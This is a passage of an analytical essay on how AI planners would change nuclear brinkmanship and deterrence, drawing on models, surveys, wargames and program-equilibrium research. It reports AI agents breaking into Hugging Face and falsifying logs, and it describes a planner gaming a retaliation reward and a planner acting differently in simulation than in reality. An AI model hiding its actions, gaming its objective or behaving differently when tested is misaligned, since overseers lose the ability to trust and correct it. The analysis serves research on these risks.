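Threatening a 5 percent chance of war can be better for A than threatening certain war. Suppose winning is worth 4 to A and 1 to B, and A loses 20 if there is a war. Suppose also that there is a 10 percent chance that B will fail to withdraw in time even if it wants to, perhaps because its orders don't reach the troops. Threatening certain war then brings A an average of 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 20, or 1.6. A 5 percent chance of war also persuades B, because it is more than B will risk. But if B fails to withdraw, A loses only 1 on average instead of 20, so this threat brings A an average of 0.9 × 4 − 0.1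 × 1, or 3.5.

However, a lottery makes a commitment less dangerous without making it easier to believe. B would still have to check that A can't cancel the launch, and also that the draw isn't rigged.

War itself can create a risk of nuclear disaster. In *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, Schram (2025) models a conventional war that might turn nuclear at any moment through a false alarm, an overambitious operation or an attack on the enemy's command system. This happens at a rate of n. Schram assumes that the war ends conventionally at a rate of α/(p(1 − p)), where p is the defender's chance of winning the conventional war and α sets how quickly conventional wars end. This second rate is lowest when the sides are evenly matched. The probability that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is n divided by the sum of the two rates.

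Suppose n is 0.01 a month and α is 0.05. If p is 0.5, the war lasts nearly five months on average and has a 4.8 percent chance of becoming nuclear. If p is 0.9, it lasts less than two months on average and the chance falls to 1.8 percent. The risk gives a state a reason to win quickly. Schram thinks this may help explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian revolution of 1956 with such force.

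Schram assumes that n is higher when launch decisions are more automated or decentralized. If automation doubled n in the evenly matched war, the chance of a nuclear exchange would rise to 9.1 percent. If AI also made conventional wars end twice as fast, the chance would fall back to 4.8 percent. Faster planners therefore wouldn't make a war more likely to turn nuclear if they sped up its end as much as they raised the rate of accidents.

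Some scholars doubt that these dangers give anyone much leverage. A contributor to RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 5*, an online discussion among specialists in international security, notes that brinkmanship rests on the assumption that inadvertent war is a strong possibility. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser, cited by Pauly and McDermott, write of a "brinkmanship myth". Pauly and McDermott report that some studies find few threats of this kind in the historical record because leaders try to stay in control. They reply that this is the wrong place to look, because leaders are themselves a source of chance.

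### How much of the human element remains

Pauly and McDermott argue that a leader with full control over nuclear weapons can still frighten a rival, because nobody can be sure what a person will do when angry, humiliated or afraid. They consider this uncertainty decisive. They identify three sources of chance: accidents, a leader's loss of self-control, and a leader's loss of control over others. They support the argument with psychological research and many historical cases, but don't test how often each source has changed the outcome of a crisis.

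An optimizing planner would not panic or want revenge unless its designers gave it such tendencies or it learned them from human examples. But Pauly and McDermott also count false alarms and misreadings of the enemy as failures of self-control, and a planner can be subject to both. It may also respond unpredictably to a situation unlike anything in its training data, and a rival could fear that as it might fear a leader's temper.

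If the planner only gives advice, the leader's emotions still affect the decision. A president advised to ignore an insult can reject the advice. The rival then has to predict both the recommendation and the president's response to it, so an advisory planner could leave a crisis as uncertain as before.

Unpredictability doesn't always help the side that has it. In 1969 President Richard Nixon tried to convince North Vietnam and the Soviet Union that he might do anything to end the Vietnam War, an approach he called the "madman theory". He sent 18 bombers with thermonuclear weapons toward Soviet airspace, and two of them flew dangerously close to each other. North Vietnam did not give in. One of its senior diplomats later explained that Nixon's threat became less impressive as he withdrew American troops.

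Pauly and McDermott argue that a rival has a reason to comply with such a threat only if it expects compliance to end the danger, and it can't expect that from somebody who is truly out of control. Suppose B thinks there is a 6 percent chance that A's erratic planner will cause a disaster if B stands firm, and the same chance if B withdraws. B should stay, because withdrawing would give up the strip without making B any safer. An AI planner that nobody can interpret might therefore win few concessions, even if it terrifies its rivals.

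Loose control over subordinates raises the same difficulty. In 1757 the French general Montcalm warned the British defenders of Fort William Henry that once his cannon opened fire, he might be unable to restrain his Indigenous allies. The British held out for another week, then surrendered on a promise of safe passage. Some of the allies, who felt the terms cheated them of plunder they had earned, attacked the retreating column. A planner that relies on autonomous forces to make a threat frightening must be able to call them off when the rival gives way, and must convince the rival beforehand that it can.

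### Signals that put no crew in danger

States send signals by putting their own people at risk, and autonomous weapons also affect these signals. Schelling thought that a fighter jet buzzing another aircraft was the purest real example in international affairs of a threat that leaves something to chance. The pilot might misjudge the distance and die. An uncrewed fighter could make the same maneuver, but how much the rival should infer from it is debatable.

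One argument is that uncrewed patrols put too little at risk to be a strong signal of how much a state values the disputed strip. Suppose a state expects to lose 2 from a month of crewed patrols but only 0.2 from uncrewed ones. A state that values winning at 1 would not accept a loss of 2 even if it were certain to win, but a state that values winning at 4 might. The rival can therefore infer from crewed patrols that the strip is worth at least 2 to the state sending them. It learns much less from uncrewed patrols, because both kinds of state might send them.

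Losing a machine is also less likely to start a war than losing a crew. Pauly and McDermott recall that two American administrations tried to avoid war with Spain, but the destruction of the battleship *Maine* in Havana harbor in 1898 so angered Congress that it chose war. Losing an uncrewed ship would probably have caused less anger. If so, uncrewed patrols are safer than crewed ones but, for the same reason, less effective as a threat.

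But brinkmanship relies on danger to the whole country, and removing the crew may leave that danger in place. If uncrewed patrols carry a 6 percent risk of nuclear war, a state with a resolve of 4.8 percent won't send them, however cheap the aircraft are. The risk may be higher than with crewed patrols if the machines are harder to control than trained pilots. Low costs can also make a threat more persuasive by letting a state keep up its patrols for years against a rival that might have hoped to outlast it.

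Autonomous weapons should therefore most weaken signals that consist mainly of exposing troops. For example, a small garrison in an ally's capital reassures the ally because the soldiers' deaths would create pressure at home to join the war. Losing robots would create much less pressure. Autonomy should have less effect on threats that depend on forces being hard to control.

### Threats backed by automated launch

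A state could go further and let a machine decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, argue that this would make a threat more believable, because a computer does not factor in that a launch would be irrational or ruinous unless someone programs it to. They tested the idea in three survey experiments in the United Kingdom.

The scenario is set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, humans keep control of the weapons. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning sensors detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American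 intelligence agencies have confirmed that Putin gave the order, and in the second, the automated system is on.

The first two experiments surveyed members of the public, who each read one version. The third surveyed members of Parliament (MPs), who read both versions in random order. The table shows the effect of automating the threat, compared with keeping the same threat under human control.

| Sample | Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Support for using missiles or strike aircraft anyway | Perceived chance of an accidental launch |
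|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

In the first experiment, 20 percent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed defying it, compared with 10.9 percent of those who read the other version. In both groups, between 42 and 47 percent supported defying Putin. The second experiment left out a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The effect on support was then too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the first result may have depended partly on that stark wording.

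The preprint also gives results for a vaguer warning that didn't mention nuclear weapons. Among the MPs, making the nuclear threat explicit had a larger effect than automating it. On a seven-point scale, their willingness to back down was 0.39 points higher with an explicit threat under human control than with the vague warning, and automating the explicit threat added another 0.18.

The MPs put the chance that Russia would carry out the threat at about 39 percent in both versions, yet fewer supported military action when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a machine was involved, and backed down to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought an unprecedented automated threat would make backing down easier to justify to voters.

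An optimizing planner might not respond the same way. In a single decision, its best action is the same whether it puts the chance of a launch at exactly 39 percent or treats 19 and 59 percent as equally likely, because the average is 39 percent in both cases. How easily a minister could explain the retreat wouldn't affect the planner's choice unless its objective included public opinion. Automation might therefore do more to make human leaders back down than to make a planner advise them to. These experiments can't show whether this is true, because every respondent was human.

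Survey answers are also weak evidence of what a cabinet would do with troops in the field and only hours to decide. Respondents faced no consequences for their choice and couldn't consult allies or send a message to Moscow. The scenario concerned a single country and a leader who had already made nuclear threats over Ukraine. Respondents were also told that the automated system was on. In a real crisis, a government would have to judge whether the system existed, was active and could be overridden, and these doubts might cancel the advantage found in the experiments.

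The Soviet Union built something like this during the Cold War, though it left the decision to launch to a human. The system, called Perimeter or Dead Hand, may still be active in some form. Once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working communications link to the leadership. The lack of a link was taken to mean that the leaders were dead, and the system then transferred the authority to launch to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

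That official could still have judged that the machine was wrong. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided the warning was a computer error and did not report it to his superiors. A fully automatic launch system would have no one in Petrov's position. The United States, China, Britain and France have each made some public commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but Russia has not.

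Perimeter would have been little help in winning a dispute over a strip of land. It responded only to a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil, so switching it on added little to the risk of a conventional standoff. It was useful for persuading an enemy that killing the Soviet leadership would not prevent retaliation.

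## When mutual deterrence is stable

A system like Perimeter supports mutual deterrence, in which each side expects to lose more from retaliation than it would gain by attacking.

Let G be A's gain from attacking, C the cost to A of B's retaliation, and p the probability that B retaliates. A does better to hold back when

pC > G

If G is 5 and C is 100, any probability of retaliation p above 5 percent is enough to deter A. This low threshold is the strongest reason to expect two optimizing planners to restrain each other. A's planner doesn't have to trust B or know what B wants, and its estimate of p can be far off. If the true probability is 90 percent and the planner estimates 20 percent, it still holds back.

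In this condition, p is the probability that B can and will retaliate with the forces that survive A's first strike, so even a large arsenal will not deter A if A can destroy it before B uses it.

The condition also has to hold for both sides. Suppose A could destroy nearly all of B's forces, so that A would face only a 4 percent chance of retaliation, while B would face a 90 percent chance. A then gains 1 on average by attacking. B's planner can calculate this, so it expects an attack in which B would lose 100. B would lose only 85 on average by striking first (a gain of 5 minus 90), so A's military advantage makes A less safe by giving B a reason to strike first.

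Even a p above 5 percent may not be enough to deter A in a crisis, when B might be about to attack. Let q be the probability that B is about to attack, and suppose A would lose 100 in the attack unless it struck first. A then loses 100q on average by waiting and 100p − 5 by striking, so it should wait only if q is below p − 0.05. If p is 95 percent, A should wait unless it is more than 90 percent sure that B is about to attack. If p is 6 percent, A should strike if it thinks the chance of an attack is even slightly above 1 percent.

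Forces that are nearly certain to retaliate remove most of the reason for preemption. Horowitz calls a situation strategically stable if two sides that want to avoid war feel no pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. Stability in this sense does not rule out deliberate war.

### Forces that survive a first strike

Suppose B has ten mobile missile launchers, any one of which could inflict the full loss of 100, and A has a 90 percent chance of destroying each. A destroys all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so B has a 65 percent chance of being able to retaliate. To reduce that chance below 5 percent, A would need a success rate of about 99.5 percent against each launcher.

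This assumes that A's successes are independent of each other. If A had broken the code that all ten launchers use to report their positions, it might find every one of them. B's safety would then depend on that one code, however many launchers it had.

Researchers disagree about whether AI will make mobile launchers and submarines easier to find, and Horowitz sets out both sides in his 2026 article. Drones could watch the launchers continuously, and algorithms could combine data from many sensors almost in real time. Sensors in narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect submarines passing through.

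However, a launcher may move after a drone spots it and before a missile arrives. An attacker would have to track all the launchers at once, across a large country that was trying to hide them. Underwater drones have little power and can't easily communicate, and covering even a known submarine route would take a very large number of sensors. Horowitz concludes that the effect on these forces is unclear.

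AI could also help the side trying to hide its forces. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, argue that it could make retaliatory forces more resilient. Horowitz notes that uncrewed bombers or submarines that stayed out for months could help a country with few nuclear weapons. But their operators might lose control of them. Depp and Scharre cite a small US Army drone that flew more than 600 miles from southern Arizona to Denver in 2017 after its operators lost contact.

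A state's belief that its nuclear forces are vulnerable can be dangerous even if it is wrong. Experts convened by the research institute RAND warned that better intelligence analysis could convince countries that their nuclear forces were increasingly vulnerable, and that these countries might respond drastically, according to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018). If B wrongly believes that A can find all of B's launchers, B may prepare to fire them early, which gives A a real reason to fear an attack.

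### Time to decide

A state whose forces can survive an attack doesn't have to respond to an alarm at once. It can wait to see whether anything explodes, so a false alarm does no harm. A state with vulnerable forces may choose to launch on warning, which means firing after its sensors report an attack but before it lands.

Horowitz describes how AI could push states to launch nuclear weapons on warning of an attack or to delegate the launch decision to commanders. If AI speeds up conventional war, leaders may fear losing before they have time to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. But nuclear war plans already allow for a rapid conventional defeat, and faster detection of a launch would give leaders more time to decide.

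Horowitz tries to reconcile these arguments by looking at how trust in a technology changes. At first people may trust it too much. An algorithm that detects missile launches, for example, would have to learn from simulated attacks, and an overconfident officer might not question its mistakes. After some accidents, people may trust it too little and ignore a system that could have exposed a false alarm. Horowitz expects the danger to be greatest in the early period of overconfidence.

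The United States confirms a possible missile attack by two independent methods, such as satellites and ground radar. Depp and Scharre raise the possibility of also requiring two AI systems with different algorithms and training data. Two copies of one model would add little, because they would probably make the same mistakes.

### Attribution and the planner's objective

B can't punish an attacker it can't identify. Attribution is fairly easy for a missile launched from A's territory but harder for a cyberattack or a mine laid by an uncrewed submarine.

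B may also blame A for an attack by someone else. Let f be the probability that B punishes A even if A holds back. Attacking raises A's chance of punishment only from f to p, so the condition for deterrence becomes

(p − f)C > G

Suppose state A would gain 5 units from a cyberattack on state B and lose 20 if B punished it. If B would punish A with probability 0.6 after an attack and 0.4 even without one, attacking adds only 4 to A's expected losses, which is less than the 5 it gains, so A should attack. A state that retaliates on weak evidence therefore weakens its own deterrent, because its rivals avoid less punishment by not attacking.

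C is the harm from retaliation as measured by the objective of A's planner. If that objective leaves out civilian deaths and scores a loss of 100 as 4, even certain retaliation won't deter an attack that gains 5. The same problem arises if the objective covers only the next month and most of the harm would come later.

B also has to know what A's planner values. A 2020 article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan points out that a rival may be rational in a different way, and that effective deterrence requires knowing what it values and fears. If A's planner gets credit only for preserving A's fleet, B should threaten the fleet. A threat against A's cities would horrify A's government but not change the planner's advice. Threats may also fail for less obvious reasons, as they often did with language models in simulated nuclear crises.

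### Retaliation that gains nothing

Suppose A has attacked and B has lost 100. Retaliating wouldn't recover any of that, and might provoke a further attack in which B would lose another 20, so an optimizing planner in B's position would not retaliate. If A's planner knows this, p is zero and A can attack safely. Two planners that always optimized and fully understood each other would therefore not deter each other.

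An attack is worthwhile for A only if A is more than 95 percent sure that B won't retaliate, and A will seldom know enough about B's planner or the leaders it advises to be that sure. Deterrence would weaken if A obtained a copy of the planner and could test how it responds to an attack.

Retaliating may also benefit B by destroying forces that A was about to use in a second attack, or by discouraging other rivals. If these benefits are worth more than 20, retaliation is B's best response. They are most likely to be large after a limited attack, which leaves B with much to protect.

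B could also build a planner that always retaliates, even when it gains nothing by doing so. This makes the threat believable as long as A knows about the planner and B's operators can't stop it. Depp and Scharre explain that Perimeter was also meant to give Soviet leaders more time. If they knew retaliation would follow their deaths, they had less reason to launch in a hurry.

A planner that can launch without human approval could retaliate for an attack that never happened. Suppose there is a 0.5 percent chance each year that a false alarm passes all of the planner's automatic checks. Over 20 years, the chance of an accidental launch is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5 percent. If each launch also needs approval from a human officer who catches nine out of ten such errors, the chance falls to about 1 percent.

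The officer might also refuse to launch after a real attack. If the officer refused half the time, the probability of retaliation might fall from 90 percent to 45 percent. That is still nine times what B needs to deter an unprovoked attack. The drop weakens deterrence more in a crisis, because A should now preempt if it is more than 40 percent sure that B is about to strike, instead of 85 percent. An automatic system therefore adds most to deterrence when a state's forces are so vulnerable that p is close to the threshold. Horowitz suggests that autocrats may also want automation because they fear their soldiers would disobey an order to launch.

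Rewarding the planner for retaliating could create another problem. Suppose its designers add 30 points to its score each time it punishes an attack. If a border raid lowers its score by 10 and the reprisal lowers it by 5, the planner scores 15 points more than it would have in peace. It then has a reason to provoke raids or to classify accidents as attacks. Designers could avoid this by requiring retaliation without rewarding it.

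The political scientist James Johnson thinks using AI in strategic decisions is fundamentally destabilizing because it replaces human empathy, intuition and critical thinking. These qualities could prevent a mistaken launch, though an enemy that counted on them to prevent retaliation might be more willing to attack. Depp and Scharre would rather strengthen retaliatory forces than automate their use. Strengthening the forces improves deterrence while keeping a human officer in the launch decision.

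### Restraint in repeated disputes

Most disputes don't threaten either side with destruction, and many recur. A state tempted to seize a fishing boat this month has to consider what its rival will do next month. Even if attacking is the dominant strategy in a single round, as in the prisoner's dilemma, the prospect of future rounds can make restraint worthwhile.

Let T be the payoff for attacking a restrained rival, R the payoff for mutual restraint and P the payoff when both attack. Suppose that each planner holds back until the other attacks, and from then on always attacks. As in Fearon's model of recurring disputes, δ is the value of the next round relative to the present one. Permanent restraint is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). Attacking now brings T once and P in every later round, for a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when

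R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

For the payoffs 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 1/2. If δ is 0.9, restraint is worth 30 and attacking is worth 14. If δ is 0.3, restraint is worth about 4.3 and attacking about 5.4.

Patience makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. If each planner expects the other to attack in every round, attacking is still the best response, however much they value the future. Patience can also make restraint harder when power is shifting, as Fearon's model shows.

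Slow detection makes restraint harder to sustain. If B takes k rounds to notice that A is attacking, A collects the temptation payoff k times, and with these payoffs the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1/2. A five-round delay raises the required δ to about 0.87. A planner that notices small violations quickly could therefore make restraint easier to sustain.

Permanent punishment is dangerous if planners make mistakes. If each side has a 1 percent chance of attacking by accident in each round, peace has a 63 percent chance of ending for good within 50 rounds. A shorter punishment may be enough to deter attacks. With a δ of 0.9, a planner gains 2 now by attacking, but would then lose 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 2, or 3.42, over two rounds of mutual attack. After those rounds, both sides can return to restraint.

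A known final round removes the reason for restraint, however patient the planners are. Many of Chupilkin's agents wrote out the backward induction, in which both planners attack in the last round and therefore in every earlier one.

An AI planner could face a final round that its government never intended, for example if its designers score its performance only up to the end of a campaign or if it knows when a new version will replace it. An uncertain end is less harmful to restraint than a known one. If each round has a 10 percent chance of being the last, the dispute lasts ten rounds on average, but there is always a 90 percent chance of another round. Restraint can then survive as long as the planner doesn't discount the future heavily for other reasons. A known end also does less harm in an assurance game, where mutual restraint is an equilibrium even in the last round.

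### The stability-instability paradox

Deterring nuclear war may encourage smaller wars, an idea scholars call the stability-instability paradox. In an essay written in 1961, the political scientist Glenn Snyder argued that a more stable nuclear balance makes peace less stable at lower levels of violence.

Suppose A would gain 1 from a border raid and lose 100 in a nuclear war. The raid is worthwhile if it has less than a 1 percent chance of leading to nuclear war. Because both nuclear arsenals are secure, A may be confident that B will never risk its own destruction over a border post. A may then put the chance of nuclear war at 0.1 percent and attack.

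Researchers disagree about why the paradox occurs. In the *red-line model*, states raid because they think mutual deterrence will stop the fighting from becoming nuclear. In the *brinkmanship model*, the fighting might become nuclear despite everyone's efforts, and states use that risk to win concessions.

*Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare* (Johnson, 2024) argues that the red-line model makes limited war look safer than it is. Johnson expects AI-enabled weapons to leave less time for de-escalation, make the battlefield more confusing and create new kinds of accident and misunderstanding. He also thinks safer technology may encourage states to take more risks. He quotes Jervis's comparison with the game of Chicken, in which drivers with better brakes just go faster to be as intimidating as before. For example, if AI made each raid a fifth as dangerous, a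 state could launch five times as many at about the same total risk.

Johnson illustrates his argument with fictional scenarios. In one, set in 2030, a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an uncrewed Chinese vessel and sinks it. Within 20 minutes, bots, deepfakes and false-flag operations have made the incident unmanageable for Beijing. China and the United States have both rushed AI advisory systems into service, and the crisis ends in a nuclear exchange.

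A scenario like this can show how a war might start, but not how likely it is. Johnson says he is illustrating the danger, not predicting it, and acknowledges that fictional accounts of future wars can be contrived. The historical evidence for the paradox is also disputed. Most studies examine two rivalries, between the United States and the Soviet Union and between India and Pakistan. States that already fight each other may also be more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, which would produce the same pattern even if the weapons didn't cause the fighting.

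The disagreement matters because a planner has little data from which to estimate the risk. If each raid had a 2 percent chance of causing a nuclear war, 50 raids would still have a 36 percent chance of passing without one. A planner that took those 50 raids as proof of safety would recommend another, although it would lose 1 on average.

### RAND's wargame with human and machine decisions

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, describes an early attempt to explore these problems with a wargame. The game covered a conventional conflict in a future East Asia where China was the dominant power and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All sides had AI and autonomous weapons, and the players could choose how much autonomy to give their systems.

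The Sasakawa Peace Foundation article recounts the game move by move. The United States and Japan held exercises with their ships' missile defenses on fully autonomous settings, and China only watched. China's AI then sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans couldn't see the point of the blockade, and it failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. It later shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines.

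The United States and Japan responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths. China fired missiles at their fleets, and the fleets withdrew with some casualties. China then declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers if the game had continued. In RAND's interview *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong says that the first deaths "really raised the temperature".

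RAND reports that in its wargame, the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, and players used the autonomy settings to signal their resolve. It suggests that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. Escalation seemed least likely when people made the decisions and machines did the fighting, which was mostly how the American and Japanese side operated. It seemed most likely when machines made the decisions and people did the fighting. But the American and Japanese approach let China decide when to escalate.

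In RAND's game, the side that relied more on human decisions made the first move that killed people. China may have seen attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft as low-risk pressure, but its opponents found the losses unacceptable. The game therefore shows how people and machines might misread each other, but it is less informative about two planners that both calculate well. RAND calls the report exploratory, and the war might have gone differently with other players.

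Other games have given different results. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that varying the level of AI capability had no observable effect on players' strategy in randomized crisis simulations in early 2023. NSI's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a Taiwan crisis exercise in which the human team kept raising the stakes while the AI team tried to limit the confrontation. In League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), AI players led two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. The states avoided war over several turns but staged nuclear demonstrations.

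### The US-China channel for AI incidents

A state that has caused an accident can try to explain it before its rival retaliates, but an attacker would also claim it was an accident. A warning is more convincing if it arrives before the rival has noticed anything, because an attacker would lose the advantage of surprise by sending it.

Suppose one of A's AI agents breaks into the computers of B's power grid, and B thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. A would give an early warning 80 percent of the time after an accident, but only 5 percent of the time after a deliberate attack. An early warning then lowers B's estimate of the chance of an attack from 50 percent to about 6 percent. If no warning comes, the estimate rises to 83 percent, so a warning channel can make silence more alarming.

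Something similar has already happened without a government ordering it. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that in July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that a similar incident between them was not a deliberate attack.

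In September 2026 President Trump and President Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI by November, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Shortly before the two leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 18 and 19, The Straits Times still described the channel as an idea they would try to bring closer to completion. As of November 17, public statements had not specified who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

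After the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The promise appears to go further than the one Presidents Biden and Xi made in November 2024, which concerned human control of nuclear weapons. The new promise would still allow an official to approve an AI planner's recommendations without examining them.

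The technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first have to require AI companies to report serious incidents at home, and then agree on when to notify each other. In the example above, if A often didn't know what its companies' agents were doing, it might warn B after only 20 percent of accidents. B would then learn little from the absence of a warning, which would raise its estimate of the chance of an attack only from 50 to 54 percent. An early warning would also reassure B less, because it would leave a 20 percent chance of an attack.

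Horowitz suggests an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems, modeled on the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. That agreement slightly reduced the risk of accidental conflict by having the two navies share information and notify each other. He thinks an AI version would work best in peacetime, since neither side can directly observe how autonomous the other's weapons are. States might also worry that sharing information would reveal their capabilities or help a rival improve its systems.

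In a crisis, officials would need time to confirm what had happened and reach someone with the authority to respond. They would have that time only if neither side feared losing its forces first.

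## Conditional commitments between planners that can inspect each other

A planner is software, so a rival could in principle read, copy or run it before deciding what to do. Each planner could then make a conditional commitment, whose content depends on what the rival does or has committed to. Such commitments might let two planners avoid some conflicts that two governments could not.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation, lists commitment problems and information asymmetries among seven factors that could lead AI systems into conflict, miscoordination or collusion. These two are also Fearon's main explanations for war. Research on programs that inspect each other offers a remedy for both, though most of the evidence is proofs about idealized programs.

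### Restraint toward an exact copy

In the prisoner's dilemma, two planners that meet only once both attack and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Tennenholtz showed in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) that they can do better if each submits a program that reads the other's program before acting. For example, both can submit a program that holds back if the rival's program is identical to it and attacks otherwise.

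The two texts match, so both programs hold back and each side gets 3. If A submitted anything else, the texts would differ, B's program would attack, and A would get at most 1. Neither side can gain by changing only its own program, so the pair is a *program equilibrium*, an equilibrium of the game in which each side chooses a program.

The punishment comes in the same round, so this restraint doesn't depend on future rounds the way restraint in a repeated dispute does. Attacking would still be A's best response to any fixed move by B, but A can't switch to a program that attacks without also changing B's move.

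Tennenholtz also proves that programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each side at least as much as it could secure while the other was trying to punish it. In the borderland dispute, with even odds and war costs of 0.1 each, this covers every division that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6. Inspection makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because mutual attack remains an equilibrium. A program that always attacks is a best response to another that always attacks.

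The copy-matching program is older than Tennenholtz's paper. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) finds it in work by McAfee from 1984 and Howard from 1988. Even a trivial difference between the two programs, such as a renamed variable, makes both attack. Rival armed forces would be unlikely to write identical planners, since their weapons, maps and languages differ. Each could put the same short program in charge of its own planner, but they would first have to agree on every character of that program.

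### Restraint toward a program that works differently

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that doesn't need the rival's code to match its own exactly. With a small probability, say 1 percent, it holds back without looking at the rival. Otherwise it runs the rival's program to see how the rival would act against it, and copies that action.

If the rival uses a similar program, each run starts another run inside it. The chain stops when one program holds back without running the other, which takes about 100 runs on average. The program that started the last run holds back in response, and so does every program before it. Both sides therefore hold back, however differently their programs are written. Against a rival that always attacks, the program holds back only 1 percent of the time. That rival averages 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04, much less than the 3 it would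 get if both sides held back.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that a program of this kind is easy to implement and can deal with rivals that are hard to interpret. B only has to run A's planner, not understand it. But if each run took ten minutes, 100 nested runs would take almost 17 hours, which may be too long in a crisis. The method also fails against a planner that can tell a simulated crisis from a real one, because that planner could hold back in the simulation and attack in the real crisis.

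Another approach uses mathematical proof. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies a program that attacks unless it finds a proof, within a set length, that its rival will not attack it. No rival can exploit this program as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

Two copies of the program can end up holding back against each other, even though each seems to be waiting for a proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem in mathematical logic. Roughly, if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that the program holds back against its copy. If a short enough proof of this exists, the program will find it and hold back, which makes the statement true. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length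 guarantees that the proof exists if the limit is high enough, so both copies find it and hold back.

Duclaux and colleagues had a computer check this result and many others like it. They acknowledge a large gap between such toy programs and neural networks, for which nobody can yet produce comparable proofs.

### Revealing a secret on condition

A planner can read its rival's rule for holding back and still not know how strong the rival's army is. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) therefore lets each side's program decide both how to act and whether to reveal that side's private information, and both decisions can depend on the other side's program.

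Their main example is a territorial dispute in which one side has a secret weak point. For illustration, suppose A makes a single demand and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. There is an 80 percent chance that B's army is weak and would win with probability 0.3, and a 20 percent chance that it is strong and would win with probability 0.7. A weak B will accept a share of 0.2, but a strong B will accept nothing below 0.6. A's best demand is 0.8, which gives it an average payoff of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If B is strong, this demand leads to a war, which is worth 0.6 to B and 0.2 to A.

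A and a strong B would both prefer a settlement that gave B 0.7 and A 0.3 to fighting. B could prove its strength by letting inspectors in, but they would also learn which of its two bases is poorly defended. Suppose that if A raided this base, A would gain 0.1 and B would lose 0.3, while if A raided the other, A would lose 0.2. Without an inspection, A wouldn't raid, because picking a base at random would lose it 0.05 on average. After an inspection, A would know which base to raid, and the raid would leave B with only 0.4. A strong B therefore keeps the inspectors out and fights.

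Under conditional disclosure, B's program reveals the army's strength, and with it the weak point, only if A's program is bound to accept the agreed settlement and leave the base alone. A can see this condition before B reveals anything. If A's program doesn't meet it, A learns nothing and still averages 0.68. If it does, A gets 0.8 from a weak B and 0.3 from a strong one, which averages 0.70. A therefore does better by accepting the condition, which avoids a war.

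DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that programs like these can support any efficient settlement that gives each side at least what it would get if the other side punished it. The proof has demanding conditions. Each side must be able to withhold its private information but not fake it, its promises must be binding and readable by its rival, and both sides must aim for the same settlement. Under these conditions, private information need not cause a war.

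DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt Oesterheld's program so that the two sides don't need identical code. This version is slightly exploitable because it sometimes cooperates without checking. If it does so with a probability of 1 percent, a cheat can gain at most about 2 percent of the highest payoff in the game. They acknowledge that no current human institution or AI system is as transparent and as able to commit as their model requires.

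### Facts that neither side knows

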